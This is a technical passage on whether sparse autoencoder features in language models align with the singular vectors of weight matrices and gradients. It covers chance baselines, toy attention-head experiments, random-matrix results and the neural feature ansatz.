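Principal angles compare two whole subspaces, such as the span of a group of features and the span of a group of singular vectors. If the columns of A and B are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen in each subspace. A floor and a wall have principal angles of 0 and 90 degrees, because they share a line but are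 otherwise perpendicular. One small angle therefore shows only that the subspaces nearly share one direction. Sun and colleagues report the median angle when they compare the subspaces of frequently active features in different layers.

### Which directions to compare

A feature can be compared with a singular vector only if both belong to the same space. In GPT-2 Small, the first matrix of an MLP layer maps the 768-dimensional residual stream to 3,072 neurons, and the second maps the neurons back to the residual stream. A residual stream feature can therefore be compared only with the input-side singular vectors of the first matrix or the output-side singular vectors of the second. A match on the input side suggests that the layer reads the feature, while a match on the output side suggests that the layer writes it.

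Encoder directions detect features and decoder directions write them, so it is natural to compare encoder directions with input-side singular vectors and decoder directions with output-side ones. Which direction is used can completely change the result. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) computed the inner product of each SAE feature's encoder and decoder directions. In every modern SAE design examined, the values formed two clusters, one near 1 and one near 0. For features in the cluster near 0, the two directions are nearly perpendicular, so they can't both match the same singular vector. Brzozowski and Chung regard these features as artifacts of training. Features with higher inner products tended to reappear in other SAEs (a correlation of 0.65) and to get better explanation scores (0.32).

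One training method forces the inner product of a feature's encoder and decoder vectors to be exactly 1, but the vectors can still point in different directions. For example, a decoder vector of length 1 and an encoder vector of length 2 have an inner product of 1 when they are 60 degrees apart.

Overlap between features can also lower the cosine between a feature and the direction that detects it. Suppose an attention head should respond to a₁ = (1, 0) but not to a₂ = (0.8, 0.6). It has to read along a direction perpendicular to a₂, such as (0.6, −0.8). The cosine of this direction with a₁ is only 0.6, even though the head detects only a₁.

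Franco and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a head should respond to only one pair of features, the best singular vector on the side that reads a₁ is proportional to Σ⁻¹a₁, where Σ is the sum of aᵢaᵢᵀ over all features. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ is a form of whitening, which shrinks the directions that many features share. Multiplying the singular vector by Σ before taking the cosine reverses this. In the example, Σ has rows (1.64, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.36). Multiplying (0.6, −0.8) by Σ gives (0.6, 0), which raises the cosine with a₁ from 0.6 to 1.

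In a real model, Σ is unknown, but one can estimate it from an SAE's decoder directions or from the covariance of the activations, which is proportional to Σ if all features are independent, equally common and equally strong. Multiplying by Σ pulls every vector, even a random one, towards the directions that many features share, so the random baseline needs the same correction.

### What chance gives

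In n dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n, or 0.036 for n = 768. The largest of 768 such cosines is typically about 3.4 standard deviations from zero, or 0.12. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, each with a QK matrix of rank at most 64, so searching either the left or the right singular vectors of all the heads covers up to 9,216 vectors. For that many random directions, the largest cosine is typically about 4 standard deviations from zero, or 0.14.

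| Dimensions | Singular vectors searched | Typical largest absolute cosine for a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.61 |
| 768 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 768 | 768 | 0.12 |
| 768 | 9,216 | 0.14 |
| 2,304 | 2,304 | 0.08 |

Searching twelve times as many vectors barely changes the highest cosine expected by chance, but the number of dimensions changes it a lot. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* notes that the probability of a random direction reaching a given cosine falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. In 768 dimensions, the probability that its absolute cosine with a given vector exceeds 0.5 is less than 2e⁻⁹⁶.

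A cosine must therefore be much higher in a toy model to be strong evidence of alignment. In one experiment, Franco and colleagues fixed 20 features in ten dimensions, made them increasingly crowded around one direction, and trained only the attention head. The average largest cosine stayed above 0.75 even when the crowding was close to the highest level they had measured in GPT-2. A cosine of 0.75 would be overwhelming evidence of alignment in GPT-2, but in ten dimensions it is only moderately better than the 0.61 expected by chance.

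The other measures have their own chance levels. On average, a random direction in n dimensions has k/n of its squared length in any given k-dimensional subspace, or 13% when k = 100 and n = 768. The smallest principal angle between two random 50-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space is roughly 60 degrees, whereas two random directions in that space are usually within a few degrees of perpendicular.

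All these figures are based on the assumption that features point equally in all directions, which is wrong for real models. Franco and colleagues measured how much features crowd together in SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 decoder directions per layer. In the most crowded layer, the squared cosines between the features and one direction averaged about 56/768, or 0.073, so a typical feature had a cosine of about 0.27 with that direction. A singular vector pointing along it would match ordinary features at twice the chance level without representing any of them. A fairer baseline would draw random directions with the same covariance as the features.

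### Sparsity over singular vectors

The cosine and subspace measures need a list of features, and for a real model an SAE provides only estimates. Franco and colleagues get around this by testing a consequence of alignment. A QK matrix scores a pair of tokens x and y as the sum

σ₁(x · u₁)(v₁ · y) + σ₂(x · u₂)(v₂ · y) + …

If the features that matter to the head align with its singular vectors, and a pair of tokens contains only a few of those features, a few terms should account for most of the score. Attention depends on how a token's score compares with the scores of the alternatives, so each of the contributions c₁, …, c_K is one term minus that term's average over the other tokens that x could attend to. The sum of these contributions is called the relative attention.

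They measure how concentrated the contributions are with a score from neuroscience:

S(v) = (average of |cᵢ|)² / (average of cᵢ²).

Here v is the list of contributions, not a singular vector. S(v) is 1 when all the contributions are equally large and 1/K when only one is nonzero, so a lower value means a sparser list. For example, S(v) is 1 for (2, 2, 2, 2), 0.57 for (5, 1, 1, 1), and 0.25 for (8, 0, 0, 0).

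Another measure is the smallest number of contributions whose sum reaches the relative attention. This count can give a very different impression from S(v) when contributions cancel. For contributions of (5, 4, −3, −2), the total is 4, so the first is enough and the count is 1, but S(v) is 0.91 because all four are sizeable.

S(v) can be well below 1 without any alignment. Each contribution is a product of two inner products, and if the singular vectors have no special relation to the tokens, both inner products are roughly normally distributed. With many equal singular values, S(v) is then about (2/π)², or 0.41. Unequal singular values lower it further. If half of them are zero and the rest are equal, it falls to about 0.20.

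The rotation control separates these effects from alignment. Franco and colleagues randomly rotate the u vectors and the v vectors, keep the singular values, and compute S(v) again. The rotated matrix has the same rank and the same mix of strong and weak terms, so if the singular values alone made S(v) low, it will stay low after the rotation. In Pythia-160M, the drop in S(v) during training disappeared under rotation.

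This control is much better than comparing S(v) with 1, but it doesn't account for crowding. A random rotation also moves the singular vectors away from directions that are common to many activations, so the real matrix could show better alignment than the rotated one even without a separate singular vector for each feature. A stricter version would rotate the 64 singular vectors on each side of a head only within the subspace they span. The head would still read from the same part of the residual stream, so any remaining difference in S(v) would come from the individual vectors.

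### Same direction, different function

Two directions can have a cosine of 1 and still do different things. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish three kinds of similarity between SAE features. Decoder similarity is the cosine of the decoder directions. Activation similarity measures whether the features fire on the same inputs. If h₁ and h₂ are their activities, it is

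E[h₁h₂] / √(E[h₁²] E[h₂²]).

Causal similarity compares how the model's output changes when one removes each feature's contribution.

Decoder similarity and activation similarity can take opposite extremes, even in an SAE with perfect reconstruction. If one feature fires on a word in English text, another fires on the same word in French text, and both write the same direction, their decoder similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. Conversely, two features that always fire together in fixed proportion have an activation similarity of 1, even if their decoder directions are perpendicular.

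Causal similarity depends on both firing and direction. If the rest of the model acts as a fixed linear map J, then

causal similarity = activation similarity × cosine of Jd₁ and Jd₂,

where d₁ and d₂ are the decoder directions. Features that never fire together therefore have a causal similarity of zero, however well their directions match. And perpendicular features can have the same effect, since J may send both to the same output. Real models are not linear, so for them the formula is only an approximation for small contributions.

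Bal's toy network shows that a direction can be useful for steering a model without being useful for monitoring it. In five pairs of opposite features, the matching SAE feature did not activate when one member of the pair was present, so removing the SAE feature had no effect. But forcing it to a negative value raised the output for that member 143 to 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs on average. Among matches that did activate, the cosine's correlation with how specifically removal affected the right output was 0.86 in a good SAE and 0.47 in a deliberately poor one.

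In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) tested whether decoder cosines can be used to identify which features cause others in larger models. They examined triples made up of a feature in the residual stream before a layer, a feature of the layer's MLP output, and a feature in the residual stream after the layer. A triple passed their test if removing the MLP feature changed the later feature by at least two standard deviations. In Pythia-160M, 38,125 triples passed, and in 88.0% of these, neither of the first two features had a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more with the later one. The figure for Gemma-3-4B was 53.6%, but they tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples in that model.

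A high cosine was still a useful but imperfect sign of a strong effect. In Pythia, 70.2% of triples had a strong effect when the MLP feature and the later feature had a cosine of at least 0.7, compared with 14.5% of triples overall.

These comparisons are all between SAE features, but similar ones can be made between an SAE feature and a singular vector. A singular vector has no threshold, so its activity on a token is the inner product x · v, which can be positive or negative. One can check whether this inner product rises on the tokens where the SAE feature fires. One can also remove each direction from the activations in turn and compare the changes in the model's output.

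## What theory predicts for weights and gradients

Theory can settle part of the hypothesis without experiments. The number of singular vectors limits how many features can match them, and for simple networks one can calculate which directions training should produce in the weights.

### How many features one matrix can match

Suppose two features a and b, scaled to length one, both have a cosine of at least 0.9 with the singular vector u. Split each feature into a part along u and a part perpendicular to it. The parts along u add at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to a · b. The perpendicular parts have a length of at most √(1 − 0.81) = √0.19, so they can subtract at most 0.19. Therefore

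a · b ≥ 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62.

If all pairs of features have cosines below 0.62, only one feature can lie this close to u. One more can lie this close to −u, which also counts as a match because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. Each singular vector can therefore match at most two features.

GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so one matrix can match at most 1,536 stream features on a given side. The SAEs in which Franco and colleagues measured crowding have 24,576 features per layer, so at least 93.75% of a layer's features would have no match in that matrix.

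Despite this limit, one singular vector can match two features that are near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang's features for "the" and for possessives have decoder directions with a cosine of 0.74, so a singular vector halfway between them would have a cosine of 0.93 with both. Lowering the threshold for a match also weakens the limit. For a threshold c, the 0.62 becomes 2c² − 1, which reaches zero at c = 0.71. At c = 0.5, one singular vector can match four mutually perpendicular features, since their sum has a cosine of 0.5 with each.

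This limit applies to a single matrix, but a model has many, and sixteen full-rank matrices would have enough singular vectors for all 24,576 features. In GPT-2 Small, each of a layer's 12 heads reads the stream along 64 directions for queries, 64 for keys and 64 for the content it moves, and the MLP layer reads along 768 more. Together these give one layer 3,072 singular vectors, enough for a quarter of the dictionary, and later layers add more that read the same stream. Counting therefore rules out the claim that all the features align with the singular vectors of one matrix, but not the claim that they align with those of many matrices across the model.

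### Two features 60 degrees apart

Even two features can fail to match. Take a matrix that reads features a₁ and a₂, which are 60 degrees apart, and writes them to perpendicular outputs e₁ and e₂:

W = s₁e₁a₁ᵀ + s₂e₂a₂ᵀ.

This matrix has exactly the form that the correction claim describes, with one rank-one term per feature. Its right singular vectors are the eigenvectors of

WᵀW = s₁²a₁a₁ᵀ + s₂²a₂a₂ᵀ,

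meaning the directions that WᵀW stretches without turning. When s₁ = s₂, these are a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂. The sum has a cosine of 0.87 with each feature, and the difference has an absolute cosine of 0.5 with each. Both singular vectors therefore mix the two features, although the matrix handles the features separately.

Unequal strengths help only the stronger feature:

| Strengths s₁ and s₂ | Angle between a₁ and the top singular vector | Angle between a₂ and the other singular vector |
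|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 30° | 60° |
| 2 and 1 | 7° | 37° |
| 10 and 1 | 0.2° | 30° |

At strengths 10 and 1, the SVD recovers a₁ almost perfectly. But the other singular vector must be perpendicular to the first, so it points along the part of a₂ that is perpendicular to a₁, which is 30 degrees from a₂. Making a₁ even stronger does not reduce that angle.

At these strengths, the SVD recovers the writing directions much better than the reading directions. Both left singular vectors lie within 3 degrees of e₁ and e₂, because the writing directions are perpendicular. But at equal strengths, they are 45 degrees off. The SVD returns both terms exactly only if the reading directions are perpendicular, the writing directions are perpendicular, and the strengths differ.

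### What an attention head should learn

Franco and colleagues' theorems describe conditions under which a QK matrix should have singular vectors that match features. They consider a single head in which a query token can gather information from several key tokens. The query r is the sum of a random subset of the feature vectors x₁, …, x_N, each included independently with the same probability. Each key s is a similar sum of feature vectors y₁, …, y_N. The head gives each query-key pair the score rᵀΩs, where Ω is the QK matrix, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. Training adjusts Ω until the head reproduces the attention of a "teacher" head.

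Ideally, the teacher would give a score of 1 to the pair (x₁, y₁) and 0 to every other pair of features. This is usually impossible when there are more features than dimensions. The vector Ωy₁ would have to be perpendicular to x₂, …, x_N, and if these span the whole space, only the zero vector is. Franco and colleagues instead use the teacher

Ω_T = α(Σ_X⁻¹x₁)(Σ_Y⁻¹y₁)ᵀ,

where Σ_X is the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over all features, Σ_Y is the same for the y features, and α sets the scale. With α = 1, this is the least-squares compromise, the matrix whose scores come closest overall to the ideal ones.

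They prove that Ω_T is the only matrix that minimises the training loss. The loss reaches its minimum only if the head's attention equals the teacher's on every sample. Softmax gives equal attention only if the two sets of scores differ by a constant that is the same for every key. Subtracting the score of the first key removes the constant and leaves

rᵀ(Ω − Ω_T)(sⱼ − s₁) = 0

for every other key sⱼ. Because the random tokens vary in every direction, this is possible only if Ω = Ω_T. The learned matrix therefore has rank one, and its singular vectors point along Σ_X⁻¹x₁ and Σ_Y⁻¹y₁, the whitened features.

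The whitening in this result comes from the choice of teacher. The proof shows only that the head copies the teacher, and it would work for a teacher of any rank. If the teacher combined two pairs of features 60 degrees apart on each side, the head would copy that matrix too, including singular vectors that mix the features. The theorem is good support for alignment in a head that responds to one pair of features, but not in a head that responds to several.

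If the features are isotropic, meaning they cover all directions equally, Σ_X and Σ_Y are multiples of the identity matrix. Whitening then changes nothing, and the singular vectors match x₁ and y₁ exactly. Isotropic features don't have to be perpendicular. For example, five features at the corners of a pentagon are isotropic, so a head that should respond to just one corner has a singular vector along that corner's direction. The head still responds to the neighbouring corners at 31% of full strength. In the earlier pentagon example, the SVD failed because the matrix had to respond to all five features at once.

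For features that are only roughly isotropic, Franco and colleagues prove a bound. They write Σ_X = (N/D)(I + E_X), where D is the number of dimensions, and let ‖E_X‖ be the largest singular value of E_X. A value of 0.1 means that no direction has more than 10% above or below its fair share of the features' squared length. With

τ = 4‖E_X‖‖E_Y‖ + 2‖E_X‖ + 2‖E_Y‖,

the sine of the angle between a feature and its singular vector is less than τ/(1 − τ). If the two departures are equal, they must be below about 0.07 to guarantee a cosine of 0.9, and above 0.11 the bound guarantees nothing. The SAE decoder directions for GPT-2 Small gave values of 10 to 55, depending on the layer, so the bound does not cover that model at all.

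The exact formula gives a better result than the bound. Suppose the crowding in GPT-2's most crowded layer is all along one direction, and a typical feature has a cosine of 0.27 with it. Whitening removes nearly all of the feature's component along that direction and leaves the rest, so the whitened feature still has a cosine of about 0.96 with the original. For a feature with a cosine of 0.9 with the crowded direction, that figure would be only about 0.47. Real features may crowd along several directions, which would lower these figures.

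For several pairs, the argument also requires the features to change. Franco and colleagues consider two features on each side and assume that the top singular vectors already match x₁ and y₁. They then fix the matrix and let x₂ and y₂ vary under a loss that includes the penalty (λ/2)(y₁ · y₂)². If some arrangement with y₂ perpendicular to y₁ gives the best possible attention, the minimum of the combined loss must also have them perpendicular, which follows almost directly from the penalty. Perpendicularity makes sense for a few features that matter greatly to one head, but thousands of features in 768 dimensions cannot all be perpendicular.

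Franco and colleagues confirmed the predicted alignment in toy models. But the theorems also assume that the score does not depend on the tokens' positions. Many language models rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so the effective QK matrix changes with the distance between the tokens. The Ω in the theorems is the effective QK matrix at distance zero.

### Gradients as sums of feature terms

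The correction claim concerns what training adds to a matrix, and the gradient shows this most directly. Suppose a layer takes the input h on some token and produces z = Wh. The backward signal δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to z. Increasing the weight in row j and column k by a small amount ε changes output j by εhₖ, which changes the loss by εδⱼhₖ. The gradient therefore has δⱼhₖ in that position, so the whole gradient is the rank-one matrix δhᵀ. Its right singular vector is the layer's input, as Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) point out in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* for updates from a single example.

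For n tokens, the gradient of the average loss is

G = (1/n) Σₜ δₜhₜᵀ.

Now replace each input with its SAE reconstruction plus the error eₜ that the SAE leaves:

hₜ = b + Σᵢ fᵢₜdᵢ + eₜ,

where fᵢₜ is the activity of feature i on token t. Collecting the terms for each feature gives

G = δ̄bᵀ + Σᵢ gᵢdᵢᵀ + (1/n) Σₜ δₜeₜᵀ, with gᵢ = (1/n) Σₜ fᵢₜδₜ,

where δ̄ is the average backward signal. Each feature contributes one rank-one term. It reads along the feature's decoder direction dᵢ and writes along gᵢ, the average backward signal weighted by the feature's activity. The encoder direction does not appear, although it is the natural one to compare with what a layer reads. The SAE must be trained on the layer's actual input, which in a transformer usually means the stream after a normalisation step.

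A gradient descent step subtracts a multiple of G, so it changes the layer's response to each feature through a separate rank-one correction. If a feature's backward signals cancel across tokens, its term in G disappears even if the feature is often active. Each correction changes the response to a feature already present in the layer's input, so if the layer is learning to compute a new concept, that concept's direction should appear on the writing side, in gᵢ, rather than in dᵢ.

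This derivation is weaker support for the hypothesis than it looks, because it works for any dictionary. Random directions would also give a sum of rank-one terms, with a larger error term if they reconstructed the inputs badly. Agreement with the SVD, whose terms depend only on G, would distinguish SAE features from other dictionaries.

The SVD returns the feature terms only if the dᵢ are perpendicular to one another, the gᵢ are too, and the strengths ‖gᵢ‖‖dᵢ‖ differ. The offset and error terms must also be negligible. All this is impossible for a whole dictionary with more features than dimensions, but it could hold approximately for the few features that dominate a batch. Even perpendicular features can merge, as in this example with two features that have activities of 3 and 4:

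| Batch | Gradient, up to scale | Right singular vectors |
|---|---|---|
| One token with both features | δ(3d₁ + 4d₂)ᵀ | 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂ |
| Two tokens with one feature each and the same backward signal | δ(3d₁ + 4d₂)ᵀ | 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂ |
| Two tokens with one feature each and perpendicular backward signals of equal length | 3δ₁d₁ᵀ + 4δ₂d₂ᵀ | d₂ and d₁ |

In the second batch, the features never occur together, but training must change the layer's response to both in the same way. The gradient therefore combines them in one rank-one term. A singular vector of a gradient may represent all the inputs that require the same change, even if they have different meanings.

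The weight update ΔW adds up many such gradients. The features can change during training, so the terms for one feature may have different reading directions, and their sum may have rank greater than one. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, also rescales each entry of the gradient separately, which generally changes its singular vectors.

One exact result applies to the finished weights. Many training methods use weight decay, which adds the penalty (λ/2)‖W‖² to the loss, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. When training has fully converged, the two gradients cancel, so λW + G = 0 and

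W = −G/λ,

where G is the gradient of the loss without the penalty over all the training data. The weights themselves are then a sum of feature terms, and they have the same singular vectors as the gradient, up to sign. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, multiply this equation by Wᵀ to get a formula for WᵀW. In five-layer networks trained to convergence on two sets of images, the formula's two sides were highly correlated. But in the image set whose training they tracked, the correlation was low for most of training and rose sharply only near the end. Language models usually stop training while their loss is still falling, so this equation may be a poor description of their weights.

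### Spikes along the target

In some small networks, researchers can calculate exactly how the first gradient step changes the weights. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features*, Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2024) study a two-layer network with random initial weights and normally distributed inputs that vary equally in all directions. The correct output, y = g(w* · x), depends only on the input's component along w*, so the ideal feature is known in advance.

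At the start, the network's output is close to zero, so its error is about −y. The backward signal for neuron j is then roughly −y times the neuron's output weight aⱼ, times the slope of its activation function. Replacing the slope with its average c gives a gradient proportional to −c a m̄ᵀ, where m̄ is the average of yx. Input components perpendicular to w* are unrelated to y and average out, so m̄ points along w* when there is enough data. One step therefore changes the weights from W₀ to approximately

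W₀ + u(w*)ᵀ,

where u is proportional to the output weights. Dandi and colleagues prove that the error of this approximation vanishes in large networks, for a step size proportional to the input dimension and enough training examples. The correction's singular value grows without limit as the network gets larger, while those of W₀ stay bounded. The top right singular vector of the new matrix therefore converges to w*. In this network, the SVD finds the learned feature, and the feature is a rank correction.

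The result depends on y having some linear relation to w* · x. For g(z) = z² − 1, the average of yx is zero, so the first step adds no such spike. (A spike is a singular value that stands clearly above the rest.)

With limited data, the spike points only roughly along the target. *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (Moniri, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the cosine between the two. For a linear target without noise, it is 1/√(1 + d/n), where d is the number of input dimensions and n is the number of examples. The cosine is therefore 0.71 with one example per dimension and 0.95 with ten. Noise and non-linear parts of the target lower it further.

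Moniri and colleagues also show that a single correction to the weights can produce several spikes in the activations. When the step size grows with n at certain rates, the matrix of neuron activations on new data gains one spike for the correction's response to the input, another for the square of that response, and so on, with more spikes when the step size grows faster. Components found in the activations therefore need not correspond one-to-one with corrections in the weights.

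A correction must also be strong enough to show up in the SVD of the whole matrix. *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks* (Wang, Wu and Fan, 2024) gives a formula for a signal hidden in random data, which also applies to a rank-one term added to a random weight matrix. In a large square matrix, let θ be the strength of the correction, on a scale where the largest singular value of the random part is 2. For θ above 1, the cosine between the correction's direction and the matching singular vector is √(1 − 1/θ²). For θ of 1 or less, it tends to zero. A correction as strong as the largest random singular value (θ = 2) therefore gives a cosine of 0.87, but one half as strong (θ = 1) does not show up in the SVD of W. In ΔW, the same correction could be the only term. Comparing features with W alone could therefore miss real but weak corrections.

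Real inputs vary more in some directions than in others, which can give the gradient a second strong term. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar, 2025) analyses inputs with one dominant direction, q. One part of the gradient lies along the direction in which the inputs correlate with the network's errors, as in the earlier results, and another lies along q. The gradient is close to rank one when q is slightly dominant and close to rank two when q is moderately dominant. In simulations with 750 examples in 1,000 dimensions, one spike appeared when the inputs varied about 2.5 times as much along q as along other directions, and two appeared when they varied about 12 times as much. If q is dominant enough, the terms along q are much larger than the rest. ReLU also weakened the error-related part relative to the part along q, compared with smooth activation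 functions.

The top singular vector of a gradient may therefore reflect only the direction in which the layer's inputs vary most. This is a serious possibility in language models because their features cluster around a few directions.

Activations can have spikes without any training. Wang and colleagues prove that strong directions in the input data can pass through layers of random weights, though they weaken at each layer. They also cite earlier work showing that some activation functions create spikes even when the input has none.

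### Spikes with no target signal

Training can also add strong rank-one terms that have nothing to do with the task. Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, prove that this happens in a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent on one new example at a time. As before, the correct output depends only on a few input directions. They split the first-layer weights into a signal part, which acts on these directions, and a complement, which acts on all the others. The rank-one terms appear in the complement, along with any unstructured noise, even though the inputs vary equally in every direction there.

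Each step adds a multiple of vgᵀ to the complement, where g is the part of the input outside the target directions and v determines how far each neuron's weights move. The entries of v all contain the same error, so the neurons move in a coordinated way, and this coordination persists from step to step. If v always pointed in the same direction, the steps would add up to a single rank-one term, with its left singular vector along v and its right singular vector along a random sum of past values of g. In practice the direction of v varies, but the part shared across steps still builds up into spikes.

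With 1,000 neurons and 1,000 input dimensions, the complement's largest squared singular value reached 63, compared with a maximum of about 4 for the initial random weights. This spike is only 5.5% of the complement's total squared weight, but it is 40% as large as the signal part's total. The singular values are about 8 for the spike and 12.6 for the signal, so an SVD of these weights would show at least two strong terms, only one of which corresponds to the feature that determines the output. Halving the network's size roughly halved the spike's squared singular value, so the spike is not an artifact of small networks.

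Demir and Doğan show that the spikes can increase the test error by making the output depend on irrelevant inputs. In one simulation, they froze the directions of the complement weights and trained only their lengths and the signal part, which gave a lower test error than ordinary training. Freezing also stopped the complement weights from growing, so the experiment does not isolate the harm from the spikes.

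They then trained only the output weights and a single rank-one term for the signal. With 300 neurons and 300 inputs, this cut the trainable parameters from 90,300 to 301, and the test error was essentially the same as with the frozen directions. This is good evidence that a rank-one correction can hold everything useful that the first layer learns, at least for a target with one relevant direction. But they had to supply that direction, and they could not have identified from the SVD which spike it belonged to.

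The theory covers smooth activation functions and inputs with no preferred directions, although the simulations used ReLU. On a different task, the complement might also contain something useful.

### The neural feature ansatz

Another line of theory links the singular vectors of trained weights to what the network's output is sensitive to. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) introduced the neural feature ansatz, a conjecture that training leads to

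WᵀW ∝ Aˢ, with A = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(hᵢ)∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ,

for some power s. Here f is the network's output as a function of the layer's input h, and ∇f(hᵢ) is its gradient on example i. The matrix A is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. It differs from the gradient matrix, which contains derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights.

The eigenvectors of WᵀW are the right singular vectors of W. The top eigenvectors of A are the directions in which a small change to the layer's input changes the output most. If the ansatz holds, the right singular vectors with the largest singular values are therefore these same directions.

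The original work proved the ansatz in special cases, including two-layer networks without non-linearities. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, extended this to linear networks with L layers. Their proof assumes idealised continuous training from balanced initial weights, which means that each pair of neighbouring layers satisfies WₗWₗᵀ = Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁. Training preserves this balance. For two layers, f(x) = W₂W₁x, and so

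A = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)².

Taking the square root gives W₁ᵀW₁ = A^(1/2). The same argument gives a power of 1/L for L layers. If the initial weights are unbalanced, weight decay shrinks the difference between the two sides exponentially.

For other networks, the evidence is mostly empirical. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) states the ansatz in terms of the cosine similarity between the two matrices, treated as long lists of numbers. This similarity can be high without any learning. In a five-layer linear network that Tansley and colleagues trained, it was 0.915 before training and 1.000 afterwards.

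The AGOP seems to capture something useful. One algorithm fits a simple predictor, uses the predictor's AGOP to rescale the inputs, and repeats. Boix-Adsera and colleagues found that this algorithm averaged 85.1% accuracy on 120 tabular datasets, compared with 83.7% for the same kind of predictor without the rescaling.

Critics have found non-linear networks in which the ansatz fails. Tansley and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), using one neuron for each input. Its first-layer weight matrix is the identity. When all four combinations of input signs are equally common, the AGOP is ¼ times the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and no power of the AGOP is proportional to the identity. The AGOP's eigenvectors correspond to the sum and the difference of the two inputs, although the network processes each input separately.

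The SVD does not identify the two features here either, because the identity matrix has equal singular values. Doubling the weights into the second neuron and halving its output weight does not change what the network computes, but it makes the singular values 2 and 1, and the singular vectors then match x₁ and x₂ exactly. So whether the SVD finds the features can depend on how the neurons are scaled.

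Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed a more extreme failure. Their network learns to output 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, but in nearly all of the training examples x₁ and x₂ are 1 and the other inputs are 0. On these examples the output is sensitive mainly to x₁ and x₂, so those inputs dominate the AGOP. But the weights are mostly on x₃ and x₄, whose product has a much larger coefficient. The AGOP's cosine similarity with WᵀW was below 0.068, while their own formula reached 0.994. A strong singular vector can therefore represent something very rare in the data.

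Nyström (2026), in *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, drops the power law and asks only whether WᵀW and A share eigenvectors, which is equivalent to the commutator WᵀWA − AWᵀW being zero. The two-neuron example passes this weaker test because every matrix commutes with the identity. In general, though, Nyström finds that alignment varies between layers and that a falling loss does not guarantee it. In one set of experiments, the error fell about a thousandfold, but the mismatch between the weights' left singular vectors and the pattern of active neurons did not shrink.

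Nyström also shows that apparent agreement can be misleading for weak singular vectors. In A, the term that mixes two right singular vectors of W is proportional to the product of their singular values. If the singular values are 10, 1 and 0.1, the same underlying mixing produces a term 100 times smaller for the last two vectors than for the first two. A small commutator is therefore better evidence about the strongest singular vectors than about the rest.

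Even if the ansatz held exactly, the singular vectors need not match features. Suppose two features, a₁ and a₂, are 60 degrees apart, and the output is sensitive to a₁ on half of the examples and to a₂ on the other half. The AGOP is then ½(a₁a₁ᵀ + a₂a₂ᵀ), and its eigenvectors are again the sum and the difference of the features.

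## Experiments on small models with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so when an SAE feature differs from a singular vector, researchers can't tell which of them, if either, matches a true feature. They can avoid this problem by studying small networks, where they can choose the features or derive them from the task.

### A toy attention head

Franco and colleagues started from the network in *Toy Models of Superposition*. It has N features, each a learned vector wᵢ in D dimensions. On each token, every feature is active with probability p, and an active feature gets a random strength fᵢ between 0 and 1. The token is the sum r = Σ fᵢwᵢ. The network is trained to recover the strengths from r.

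To this they added one attention head, which gives a query token r and a key token s the score rᵀΩs. A table T, filled in by hand, specifies what the head should attend to. The target score for a pair of tokens is

Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ fᵢ(r) fⱼ(s),

so Tᵢⱼ is the amount added when the query contains feature i and the key contains feature j, both at full strength. Softmax turns the target scores into target attention weights, and the loss is

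‖f − f′‖² + λ · (cross-entropy between the head's attention and the target).

Here f′ holds the recovered strengths, and λ sets the importance of attention. Training adjusts the feature vectors and Ω together. The first term pushes features apart to reduce interference, and the second rewards features that the head can pick out.

The simplest run had 20 features in 10 dimensions and a single nonzero entry in T, for feature 0 in the query and feature 1 in the key. Without the head, the features formed ten opposite pairs, one per dimension. With the head, features 0 and 1 became perpendicular to all the others. Ω had one large singular value, whose left vector matched feature 0 and whose right vector matched feature 1.

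A larger run had 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 feature pairs for the head to attend to, with target scores from 26 down to 7. All 40 features in these pairs matched singular vectors, and the singular values were in the same order as the target scores.

A run with 20 features and four pairs shows that the weights and features adapt to each other as the matches form. The first left singular vector turned towards feature 0 and settled around step 1,500, while feature 0 barely moved. The second kept shifting until about step 4,000, and then feature 1 abruptly moved as well, which fits the prediction that later features become perpendicular to earlier ones. The other pairs followed in order of their target scores.

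The result held across five random seeds, 10 to 30 features, head dimensions from 4 to 10, and values of λ spanning two orders of magnitude. In these checks, Franco and colleagues compared each feature with the singular vector that its target score predicted, which is stricter than taking the best match. Alignment failed only when features were active on fewer than about 4% of tokens, because the pairs then occurred too rarely for the head to learn them. Alignment also held when the score depended on the tokens' positions.

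Because the features are known, the toy model can also be used to test whether sparse contributions to attention indicate alignment. A few singular terms supplied most of the relative attention when one of the chosen pairs was present, and their size rose with the strength of the features. The contributions were spread out when none of the pairs was present.

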